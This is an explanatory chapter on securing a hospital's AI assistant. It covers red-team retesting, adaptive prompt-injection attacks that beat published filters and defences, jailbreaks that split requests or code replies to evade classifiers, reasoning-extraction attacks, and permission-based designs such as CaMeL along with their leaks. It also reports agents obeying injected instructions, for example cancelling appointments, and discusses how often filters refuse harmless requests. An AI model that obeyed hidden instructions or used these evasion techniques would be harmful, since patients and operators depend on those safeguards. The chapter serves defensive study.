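Differential privacy doesn't restrict how people use a model. A privately trained assistant can still give dangerous medical advice, follow instructions hidden in a letter or help a fraudster write convincing bills. The hospital needs other safeguards against these failures.

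## Do safeguards built from red-team findings hold against new attacks?

Suppose a tester hides an instruction in a letter from another clinic, and a hospital's AI assistant cancels a patient's appointment after reading it. The engineers reproduce the failure, change the system and send the letter again, and this time the assistant doesn't cancel the appointment. They have completed one cycle of finding, fixing and retesting.

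Their retest shows that this letter no longer works. If they only blocked the sentence in the letter, the tester can reword it in a minute, because the model still receives the hospital's instructions and the letter's text through the same channel. The engineers can easily mistake blocking one attack for removing the weakness behind it, since the original attack fails in both cases, so they need to try a new attack to find out which they have done.

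Developers usually fix such failures by adversarially training the model on the attacks their testers found, or by adding a classifier safeguard, a separate model that filters inputs or outputs. Both fixes rely on training examples, so an attacker will look for an input that those examples didn't cover.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Three add wording to the prompt, for example repeating the user's request after an untrusted document. Three train the model on attacks, four are filters, and the other two rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

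The researchers chose attacks to suit each defence, using four kinds of adaptive search:

- A gradient method uses the model's weights to choose changes in wording.
- In reinforcement learning, an attacking model gets a score for each attempt and learns from the scores.
- An evolutionary search has a language model rewrite the most promising attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario.
- A contest with $20,000 in prizes drew more than 500 people.

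The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The table gives the evolutionary search's results for an agent that ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and had to do office and travel tasks while reading material containing prompt injections.

| Defence | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the adaptive search | Ordinary tasks the agent completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
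| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Repeating the user's request | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 39% |

Training on known attacks did no better. Fixed attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama trained to resist prompt injection, but the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. Circuit breaking, which O'Brien and colleagues used to protect their filtered models, failed on every harmful request in the test.

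Fixed tests misled developers partly because the attacks in them were old. On OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded even with no added defence, while the adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time. A developer who added a useless filter to GPT-5 Mini would have measured an attack success rate of 0% and might have credited the filter. Many developers also build their defences from the same kind of public examples they later test on, so a defence can do well by recognising the examples.

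In a fixed test, the attacker also can't adapt to the defence. MELON, for example, runs an agent twice, the second time with a harmless request to summarise what it has read. If the agent takes the same actions both times, the instructions probably came from the material rather than the user. On one Llama model, the attacking program beat this check 76% of the time without any information about it. When given information about how MELON worked, the program wrote injections that stayed inactive during the second run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

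Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with large computing resources, because they want to know whether a defence can be broken, not how many resources that would take. Still, in the scenarios where the evolutionary search succeeded, it was often quick, with a median of 13 to 110 queries before the first success, depending on the model and defence. Against the filters, the search also received the filter's confidence score, which a real attacker might not see.

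The results don't rank the 12 defences, because the researchers tested them with different benchmarks and definitions of success. They also didn't test defences that finalise an agent's plan before the agent reads untrusted text, so their findings don't cover safeguards that work without recognising an attack.

A defence that eventually fails may still slow attackers down. In one contest challenge, the MELON defence cut the share of successful submissions against a Gemini model from 11.1% to 0.4%. But these figures are noisy. In another challenge, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with the PromptGuard filter and 9.3% without it, probably because of differences in who took part or how much practice they'd had.

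### Training against an attacker that keeps learning

Nasr and colleagues note that in earlier work on image classifiers, training on a fixed collection of attacks gave little protection against new ones. Training worked better when a program kept searching for new attacks on the model as it learned, but this protected only against the kinds of attack the program searched for.

OpenAI now does something similar for prompt injection. It trained a model called GPT-Red to attack other models while they learned to defend themselves. According to MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026), the models trained in simulated settings where they browsed the web, read emails and edited code. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-Red earned a reward for causing a genuine failure. A defender earned one for resisting the attack and still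 finishing its original task, so it couldn't earn the reward by refusing to do anything. OpenAI has used GPT-Red's attacks to train every release since GPT-5.3.

One of these attacks plants a false entry in the notes a model makes while reasoning. It succeeded against GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time but against GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no increase in needless refusals. It also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections.

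The 0.05% figure is weak evidence of how GPT-5.6 Sol would hold up against new attackers, because OpenAI had trained the model on attacks from GPT-Red. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that about 3.8% of "stronger" prompt injections still succeed against it. An attacker who can try many times would therefore probably succeed.

OpenAI also had GPT-Red attack an AI-run vending machine in its office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red cut the price of one product to 50 cents, listed an expensive item at the same price and cancelled another customer's order. Help Net Security reported in July 2026 that new safeguards for the machine were still in testing, so OpenAI had not yet shown that they worked.

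### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic's classifiers have held up much better than the filters that Nasr and colleagues tested. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers* how the company built them. The developers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which allows the model to explain high-school chemistry, for example, but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model wrote questions and answers for each category. Software then translated them, reworded them and disguised them with known jailbreak techniques, and an automated red team added new attacks.

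The developers trained two classifiers on this material. One checks the user's message, and the other checks the model's reply as it is generated and can stop it mid-sentence. Because the training starts from a description of forbidden content, the classifiers don't have to rely entirely on recognising particular attacks.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 of them actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The most successful participants mainly exploited the grading. Some replaced a harmful question with a more innocent one, and others got very long replies that scored points because of their length.

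The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product. A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. It blocked more than 95% of a set of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. However, people had spent their thousands of hours attacking the prototype, so the study doesn't show that the usable version would have withstood those attacks.

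A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported two weaknesses in this design. Attackers could split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to put back together. They could also get the model to reply in coded language, so that the reply looked harmless to a classifier that couldn't see the question.

Anthropic built an "exchange" classifier, which reads the reply together with the question, instead of training the existing classifiers on examples of both tricks. This comes closer to removing the weakness, because a classifier that sees only the reply can't make sense of some coded replies, however many examples it has learned from. Anthropic then reduced the computation the system needs in two further versions. The two-stage version screens everything with a small classifier and sends suspicious exchanges to a larger one.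 The final version replaces the small classifier with a check that takes even less computation.

In the table, a high-risk vulnerability is a jailbreak that got answers with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers on more than five of eight questions.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (old system = 100) |
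|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair of classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The exchange classifier had fewer than half as many vulnerabilities per query as the old pair, but the counts are too small to show that it is safer. The two systems had 15 vulnerabilities between them, and the exchange classifier received 24.5% of the queries. If both were equally easy to break, each vulnerability would have a 24.5% chance of belonging to the exchange classifier. The chance that it would have two or fewer is:

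0.755^15 + 15 × 0.245 × 0.755^14 + 105 × 0.245² × 0.755^13 ≈ 0.25

So luck alone would produce a result at least this favourable about one time in four. The calculation is approximate because an attacker's queries aren't independent of one another.

The same comparison between the old pair and the final version gives a probability of about 0.15. Pooling the three newer systems gives 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries and a probability of about 0.045, which is better evidence that the redesign helped. But Anthropic changed the test before running it on the last two systems. It raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and gave attackers sample questions with marking schemes, which should have helped them. It also replaced half the target questions, which could have made the test easier or harder.

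The red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to get all eight questions answered in at least half the detail. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as one universal jailbreak for roughly every 580 hours of similar effort.

More skilled attackers might need less time. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version either, but experts outside the programme did, with automated tools and a lot of effort. Government testers have since defeated deployed classifiers with automated methods.

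Anthropic's results look much better than those of Nasr and colleagues partly because Anthropic's attackers had a harder task. An attacker in the study by Nasr and colleagues could succeed by getting an agent to carry out one hidden instruction, while Anthropic's attackers needed a method that worked on eight questions and produced detailed answers. In addition, three of the four filters Nasr and colleagues tested were small models trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. If the hospital worries about a single leaked record or cancelled appointment, Nasr and colleagues' findings are closer to its situation.

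A safeguard can also make a successful attack less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tested how two disguises that got past the old classifiers affected Claude Opus 4's answers to difficult science questions. The model answered 74.2% correctly when asked plainly, but only 32.3% with one disguise and 49% with the other. The researchers warn that attackers can probably find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

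### What the filters cost

A filter that blocked every message would be impossible to jailbreak, so the hospital also needs to know how often a filter refuses harmless requests. The final version of Anthropic's classifiers flagged 0.05% of real traffic. At that rate, the classifiers would refuse 50,000 of the 100 million questions from the assistant's new customers. Some of those questions might be genuine attacks, so the number of wrong refusals could be lower.

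Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% in the earlier paper. This probably overstates the improvement, because their own version of the old system refused only 0.073%.

An average refusal rate can also hide higher rates for particular users. Sharma and colleagues found that wrong refusals increased more noticeably for chemistry questions. At the hospital, a filter for dangerous medical advice might rarely block someone booking an appointment but often block a worried parent who asks how much paracetamol is toxic.

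Some filters make an agent much less useful. The Gemini agent completed 74% of its ordinary tasks without a defence, but only 39% with Protect AI or PIGuard. PIGuard was the most robust defence in that table, but the hospital might reasonably decide not to use an assistant that fails at most of its tasks.

The classifiers now need much less compute. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, and the exchange classifier used 50% more than the old pair. Anthropic reduced this with a linear probe, a simple calculation on numbers the model already produces as it writes. The probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. If the old pair also added about 24%, the final version adds less than 1%.

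The probe made the system more robust as well as cheaper. Its scores correlated less with the larger classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, so it could catch some attacks that the larger classifier missed.

Filters can also delay the answer. A classifier that has to process a whole reply before releasing it makes the user wait, so Anthropic's classifiers check the reply as the model writes it. MELON runs the agent a second time, which adds delay and cost.

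### OpenAI's test of reasoning extraction

In November 2026, OpenAI reported a very large improvement in protecting its models' hidden reasoning, the text they generate while working towards an answer. Outsiders want this reasoning because they can train their own models on it, a practice called distillation. The resulting model may gain the original's abilities without its safeguards.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that automated attackers trying to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated safeguards. The Chinese news report *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* from IT之家 adds that the rate for reasoning from the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, and that the results combine attacks by six models.

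Some of OpenAI's changes remove a route of attack, so they don't depend on recognising attempts to use it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* describes how outside researchers gave a model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model, which wrote it out in plain text. The researchers could no longer launch the same attacks after reporting them to the developers. That result alone doesn't show whether the developers blocked more than those particular attacks, but IT之家 reports that older models with weaker safeguards can't read GPT-6.2 Astra's reasoning at all, so rewording the request to them wouldn't help.

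OpenAI also trained the new model to refuse extraction requests and added classifiers. It compared an old model with old safeguards to the new model with new ones, so readers can't tell from the two success rates which change helped most.

To check the improvement, an outsider would need to know how success was defined, how often the judge erred, and how many attempts are behind each percentage. They would also need to know which models carried out the attacks, how many tries those models had at each target, and whether they could adapt to the new safeguards or only repeated what had beaten the old ones. The best check would be to attack both versions independently, which requires access to GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards.

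Even a 0.2% success rate matters when attackers make many attempts. According to Tom's Hardware, a campaign in July 2026 sent OpenAI's models 16,000 extraction requests from more than 4,000 accounts. At a 0.2% success rate, about 32 of those requests would succeed, compared with 8,640 at 54%. That would be a large improvement, but it wouldn't stop extraction completely.

OpenAI also reports "regressions in jailbreak resistance" for the same release in its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI then adjusted what the models refuse. A developer therefore has to repeat old tests on each new version, even after fixing a different weakness.

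### When a retest is informative

The hospital should bring in new testers for its retest. The tester who wrote the first letter may try only variations on her own idea, and the engineers have already prepared for those. Nasr and colleagues compared human contestants with the evolutionary search in 29 scenarios. As a group, the contestants found a successful attack in every scenario. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75% of them, and the search succeeded in 69%. Several testers working separately are therefore likely to find more attacks than one good tester would.

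The people testing a safeguard should also know how it works, because real attackers may find out, as the attack on MELON illustrates. Sharma and colleagues described their system to the people attacking it. Participants in the contest run by Nasr and colleagues didn't know which defences they faced. They still won every challenge, but if they had failed, their lack of knowledge would have made the result weaker evidence that the defences worked.

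The test needs held-out attacks, meaning ones the engineers didn't use to build the fix. If they reword the original letter 5,000 times, train the model on 4,000 versions and test it on the other 1,000, the model could pass just by recognising that letter. Sharma and colleagues reduced this problem by holding out 5,681 attempts that used techniques missing from the training data. For one of their tests, Cunningham and colleagues used only attacks by people whose work had never gone into training, which also keeps an attacker's favourite tricks from appearing in both the training data and the test.

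The hospital should report the attackers' budget, including their hours, queries, computing power and pay. It should also state whether the attackers could adapt. If the testers didn't try adaptive attacks, as in FAR.AI's comparison, the test reveals little about such attacks, even with a generous budget.

Finally, the attackers need to test the whole system as patients will use it. In Anthropic's first bounty programme, the classifier flagged the harmful replies one participant obtained, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through before the system stopped them. This made it seem that the participant had found a universal jailbreak.

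## What can restricted permissions prevent?

Restricted permissions limit what a system can do no matter what text it receives, so unlike filters and adversarial training, they don't depend on recognising an attack. If the hospital's search tool returns only the logged-in patient's records, a man can't use the chat to read his ex-wife's test results. Ordinary code enforces the limit, and the language model can't change it.

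This is an example of least privilege, the principle that each part of a system should have only the access it needs. An assistant that answers questions about opening hours does not need patient records, and one that summarises letters does not need to send email. But many useful assistants need both private data and a way to send messages. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an agent allowed to send email can still leak sensitive data in a plausible message. To prevent that, the hospital needs rules about where each kind of data may be sent.

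### One prompt injection against an email assistant

Suppose a hospital secretary asks her email assistant to send tomorrow's appointment list to Dr Shah, using the address in Dr Shah's latest message. An attacker has sent an email in Dr Shah's name, with a hidden instruction to send all appointment lists to a different address.

A filter has to detect the hidden instruction. If it learns to, the attacker can instead write that Dr Shah has a new address. Honest colleagues send such messages too, so the filter has little evidence to distinguish the attack from a real update.

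A permission rule can forbid the assistant to send private data to any address that came from an incoming email, however the email is worded. The appointment list is private and the address came from an email, so the software blocks the message or asks the secretary to approve it. It would do the same if Dr Shah really had changed her address, so the rule also causes false alarms.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) builds on a similar principle, that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The paper describes six designs that apply this principle to different degrees.

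| Design | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads untrusted data | Change the content of an email that the plan sends |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document wrongly sorted |
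| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads untrusted text without any tools | Corrupt the text that the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a program that calls tools and other models | Corrupt the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Act through any untrusted results the model still reads |

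For an email assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also consider asking the user to confirm each consequential action. A vigilant user would catch many attacks this way but could miss data hidden in invisible characters. A fixed plan stops a prompt injection from adding actions, but the injection could still change the email's recipient. A dual-model design has a similar weakness, because the second model's draft could contain private data or a new injection aimed at one of the user's colleagues.

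### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to close these gaps by combining a fixed program with rules on data. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts. It would handle the secretary's request like this:

1. A planning model reads her request and a description of the tools, but no emails. It writes a short program that fetches tomorrow's appointments, finds Dr Shah's latest email, extracts the address and sends the list there.
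2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. The interpreter gives the email to a quarantined model, which can read text but has no tools. This model returns an address, which the interpreter stores without showing it to the planning model.
4. The interpreter labels each piece of data with its source and the people who may read it. Anything the program derives from the data inherits these labels, so the address still counts as coming from an email after the program has reformatted it.
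5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short piece of code that checks the labels and allows or denies the call. Here, it blocks the message because the address came from an untrusted source.

If the email also contained an instruction to delete the inbox, the quarantined model might try to follow it. But the model has no tool for deleting anything, and the secretary's program contains no deletion step.

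The usual test for such systems is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks and 629 attack cases. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with OpenAI's o3, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No attack covered by CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

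### What CaMeL guarantees

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add a step to the program and that no tool call runs if it breaks the policy. Both guarantees cover attacks that nobody has invented yet, but they hold only if the policy, labels and code are correct.

A policy can allow too much. For example, the hospital might decide that emails between colleagues are always safe. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that such a policy would stop leaks to outsiders but still let an attacker use the assistant to ask a colleague to approve something dangerous.

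A policy also has to cover choices within the program. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applied CaMeL's design to agents that click and type on a screen. The planning model can't see the screen, so it writes branches in advance, such as closing a cookie notice if one appears. An attacker can put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement, and the agent clicks it and lands on the attacker's website while following its program exactly. A rule against this is hard to write because the effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer. The same action could log the user in or delete a file.

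CaMeL labels whatever the user types as trusted. If the secretary pastes text from a malicious website into her request, that label will be wrong, and the planning model will treat the text as her instruction.

Labels can also get lost when one agent passes work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents under a coordinator. The coordinator sometimes copied text from a web page into its request to another agent, whose planning model then treated the text as trusted. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when each agent ran CaMeL separately. The attacks that still succeeded all involved this loss of labels. The rate fell to 0.0% when the researchers made agents send untrusted data through a separate channel that the planning model couldn't read.

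Those figures come from fixed attacks, and one of the five models, GPT-5.5, resisted all of them even without CaMeL. The researchers also left the data policies off, so they tested only the fixed program. With that set-up, the false address for Dr Shah could still have worked.

The last assumption is that the interpreter tracks data correctly. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identified two leaks in CaMeL's tracking. One arises because CaMeL labels only the steps a program takes, although a skipped step can reveal just as much. The other arises when a program is allowed to try again after the policy blocks it. Each block can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret.

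### What the restrictions cost

CaMeL may complete fewer tasks in practice than its 77% on AgentDojo suggests. Garby and colleagues report that switching on the policy checks halved CaMeL's task completion on the benchmark's banking tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues ran all 97 tasks without any attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and CaMeL completed 49. Another 22 failed because the model's program didn't do what the user wanted. A stronger model would probably reduce those failures. But the policies also blocked at least 17 harmless tasks, and a stronger model can't fix those if the rules forbid something the task requires.

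Somebody also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. For the email assistant, this means deciding which data is private, who may read it and which sources of addresses to trust. Whenever the hospital adds a tool, it has to make these decisions again.

Some tasks don't fit a program written in advance. For example, an assistant buying printer paper might find that the shop requires it to log in and enter a code sent by email. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, count only 6 tasks in AgentDojo that require an agent to change its plan along the way. They built a benchmark of 60 tasks, all of which require this. The table shows results for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

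| Defence | Tasks completed without attacks | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7% | 20.6% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| Progent (a language model writes and updates rules for each tool) | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| DRIFT (a plan that the agent may depart from after a check) | 36.7% | 1.1% |

CaMeL's perfect security score means little here, because an assistant that is switched off would get the same score. Progent and DRIFT did better by letting the agent adapt its plan, but a check that relies on a language model can be wrong or open to attack. Li and colleagues chose tasks that would expose the weakness of a fixed plan. Some of the hospital's tasks, such as sending an appointment list, probably don't need the plan to change, so the hospital should first find out how many do.

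Stronger models lose less performance under the restrictions. On industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that running CaMeL on each agent cut task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. For agents that use a screen, Foerster and colleagues kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

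Restrictions can also take effort without improving security. *INFUSE* (2026) tested agents that type commands directly into a computer. The researchers added a check on commands based on CaMeL's principle, and separately one based on Progent. Neither measurably reduced successful attacks, though the researchers limit this conclusion to their own versions of the two defences. One possible reason is that a command can do far more than a tool for sending email, so it is harder to write a rule that separates harmful commands from useful ones.

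### Misleading text and tired users

Permissions control actions, so they can't stop an assistant from telling its user something false. If a forged letter says that a patient's dose has doubled, the assistant may repeat this in a summary without breaking any rule. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers explicitly left such harms out of its goals. The secretary, who has more permissions than the assistant, might then act on the false summary.

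Other tasks require untrusted text to trigger an action. The secretary may want the assistant to read incoming emails and add any meeting requests to her calendar, and the usual solution is to ask her to approve each addition. If she gets 40 approval requests every working day and one in 10,000 is malicious, she will see a malicious one about once a year. By then she will have approved thousands of harmless ones, and she may well click "yes" without reading it.

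Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions, though they don't measure how often. The hospital can make approvals more useful by asking for fewer of them and showing the details that matter. For example, a person can judge the request "Send 43 patients' names to an address you have never used?" more easily than "Allow email?"

### Attacking the policy

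A red team cannot test a filter against every possible prompt, but engineers can test every case of the rule for the appointment list. If an address can come from the secretary, the staff directory or an incoming email, and the data is either public or private, there are only 3 × 2 = 6 combinations.

The red team can then focus on the assumptions behind the rule. It can look for harm that the policy allows, or try to get an outsider's text labelled as trusted, perhaps by adding a false address to the staff directory. It can search the interpreter for data that escapes tracking, and write requests that a busy secretary is likely to approve. Narisetty and colleagues propose a similar test, in which the attackers know the policy and the testers also record how often the system asks for approval.

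Flaws found in such a test can be easier to fix permanently. If the team discovers that the software treats addresses in email attachments as trusted, the engineers can correct that label once, and the fix will apply to every attachment, however an attacker words it.

Software can do some of the checking before an agent acts. Nikolaou and colleagues translate CaMeL's program into a diagram of every path it could take, then search the diagram for a path that breaks a rule. They could check 22 of 28 AgentDojo policies this way. The other six depended on facts available only while the program runs, such as who can currently read a shared file. Their method can also check the order of actions, such as whether an agent gets approval before disconnecting a computer from the network.

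Garby and colleagues wrote an interpreter with a computer-checked proof that it tracks data correctly. On the banking tasks, two of 1,296 attacks on their agent succeeded, and the agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did when run without its policy checks. The proof does not rule out every leak, because whether a program finishes can still reveal a little information.

There is less evidence about how well these defences withstand attackers who adapt, partly because Nasr and colleagues didn't test defences of this kind. Narisetty and colleagues attacked Progent on part of AgentDojo, using a small open model. Ordinary injections succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. They then disguised the malicious action as a routine step, hoping the language model that updates Progent's rules would permit it. This attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time, perhaps because the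 disguise also made the agent less likely to follow the injected instructions. Progent also cut the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%.

The researchers work for a company that builds security tools of this kind, and they describe their results as preliminary. They tested only one style of attack, and they did not test attacks that use only actions the rules already allow.

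## How are testing and prevention combined?

Threat modelling usually comes first, because a team needs to know which failures matter before it can choose safeguards. The team then builds safeguards against those failures, and a red team attacks the protected system. Its attacks can reveal a faulty safeguard, a gap in the threat model, or both. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle of testing, fixing and more testing before a developer decides whether to release a model.

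At the hospital, the threat model includes a patient who wants to read his ex-wife's test results. The engineers therefore limit the search tool to records linked to the patient's login. Red teamers log in as invented patients, try to open one another's records and fail. But one of them, playing a mother, can open the record of her 25-year-old son, because nobody removed the access she had when he was a child. The engineers make parental access expire when the child becomes an adult. The analysts add relatives and carers with outdated access to the threat model, and the red team then looks for other old permissions.

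Teams don't have to follow this order strictly. They may attack an unprotected prototype first to find out which safeguards it needs. The final test still has to use the protected system, because the safeguards can contain mistakes.

Updates can also undo earlier fixes. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, suggest keeping a growing collection of confirmed attacks alongside a set of harmless requests. Each new version of an input filter must block every attack in the collection and none of the harmless requests.

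### The hospital's completed table

For each of its eight threats, the hospital can now list a safeguard, a way to test it and what will remain uncertain even if the test goes well.

| Threat | Preventive safeguard | Test of the safeguard | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient asks for someone else's record | The search tool returns only records linked to the login | Invented patients try to reach one another's records, and testers check the search log | Whether every login has the right links, and whether an ex-husband knows the password |
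| A letter contains a prompt injection | Text from letters can't trigger a cancellation or send data to anyone else | Testers who know the rules write new injections | Whether a letter can mislead the assistant without triggering an action |
| A stranger extracts old messages | The hospital removes duplicates and fine-tunes with differential privacy | Testers prompt the model with the openings of archived messages and try other prompts | Whether a different prompt would work, and what the model learned from facts in many messages |
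| An employer tests whether an employee wrote to the clinic | Differential privacy protects each patient's messages as a unit | A privacy audit | How far the true privacy loss is above the audit's lower limit |
| Someone poisons the archive | A source log, a cap on messages per sender and a check for near-copies | Staff plant marked examples in a copy of the archive and count how many get through | Whether the checks would catch poison that looks like ordinary messages |
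| Someone tampers with the base model | The hospital checks the vendor's signature and limits what the model can do | Engineers swap in a deliberately hostile model and see what it can reach | Whether the vendor signed a model that already had a backdoor, and whether it would change the advice |
| A prankster books every slot | Patients must log in and can hold only two bookings | A script attacks a copy of the calendar | How many stolen or fake accounts a prankster could get |
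| The assistant misreads a dose | The chat shows the dose directly from the record | Pharmacists check answers about records with confusing doses | How often rare wording causes an error, and whether patients misread a correct answer |

The engineers can test for the tampered base model without guessing the trigger. They connect a model that deliberately tries to open other patients' records and empty the calendar. If the permissions stop this model, they should also stop a backdoored model that tries the same actions, whatever phrase triggers it. The test doesn't cover bad advice, because a model needs no special permission to tell a patient that chest pain can wait.

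After release, the last column shows staff what to watch. For example, they can look for one address used to open many accounts, or ask a sample of patients what dose they understood.

### When two safeguards miss the same attack

Hospitals often need more than one safeguard against a threat, since any one may fail. Suppose the assistant has an input filter for questions and an output filter for answers, and each misses 1 attack in 100. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of attacks, or 1 in 10,000. But an attack that gets past one filter may be more likely to get past the other, especially if the developers trained both on similar examples. If 30% of the attacks that pass the input filter also pass the output filter, both miss 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003 of attacks, or 3 in 1,000, which is 30 times as many.

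The table shows the second case for 100,000 attacks, with each filter tested on all of them:

| | Output filter blocks | Output filter misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter blocks | 98,300 | 700 | 99,000 |
| Input filter misses | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Total | 99,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

Testing the filters separately gives the same miss rates whether or not their errors are independent, so a team that reports only those rates can't tell whether 10 attacks or 300 would get past both filters. With 1,000 unrelated attacks, an attacker has about a 10% chance of getting at least one past both filters if their errors are independent, and about a 95% chance with the 30% overlap.

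The red team therefore has to attack the filters together. It can save effort by starting with attacks that it knows will pass the input filter. If 30% of these also pass the output filter, ten unrelated attacks have only a 2.8% chance of all failing (0.7^10), so a small test will usually reveal an overlap this large. Ruling out a small overlap takes many more attacks. If all ten fail, the overlap could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence), and the team would need about 300 attacks, all failing, to lower that limit to 1%.

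Testing the filters only as a pair would also be a mistake. Suppose an update stops the output filter from blocking anything. The input filter still stops 99% of attacks, so the pair may look good enough. If somebody then publishes a jailbreak that beats the input filter, neither filter will stop it. Testing the output filter separately would have revealed the fault immediately.

Safeguards are less likely to fail together if they work in different ways, so the hospital would probably gain more by combining a filter with the limit on the search tool than by adding another filter. The filter and the limit could still share a weakness. If an attacker steals a doctor's password, the search tool will return the records that the doctor is allowed to see, and the filter will not block them.

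Extra filters also refuse more harmless questions. If two filters each wrongly refuse 0.5% of harmless questions, together they refuse between 0.5% and 1%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. Among 100 million harmless questions, that is between 500,000 and 1 million refusals.

### Where to spend effort first

Prevention should usually come first when a failure is rare, irreversible or hard to trigger in a test. The company selling the assistant would need 300 million answers without a leak to show that leaks are rarer than 1 in 100 million, whereas engineers can limit the search tool in ordinary code and check every case of the rule. A leak can't be undone once a patient's employer has learned about her addiction. A backdoor with a secret trigger may go undetected through any number of tests.

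Testing should come first when nobody knows how the system will fail. Suppose a mother describes her child's symptoms to the hospital's assistant in a mixture of Somali and English. The hospital can't design a safeguard for her until it has seen what the assistant gets wrong. The assistant may misunderstand a word for pain, or it may give good advice that she can't follow, and these problems need different solutions.

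Testing first also makes sense when a safeguard is burdensome. For example, the hospital can find out which tasks are exposed to prompt injection before it imposes a fixed plan on all of them.

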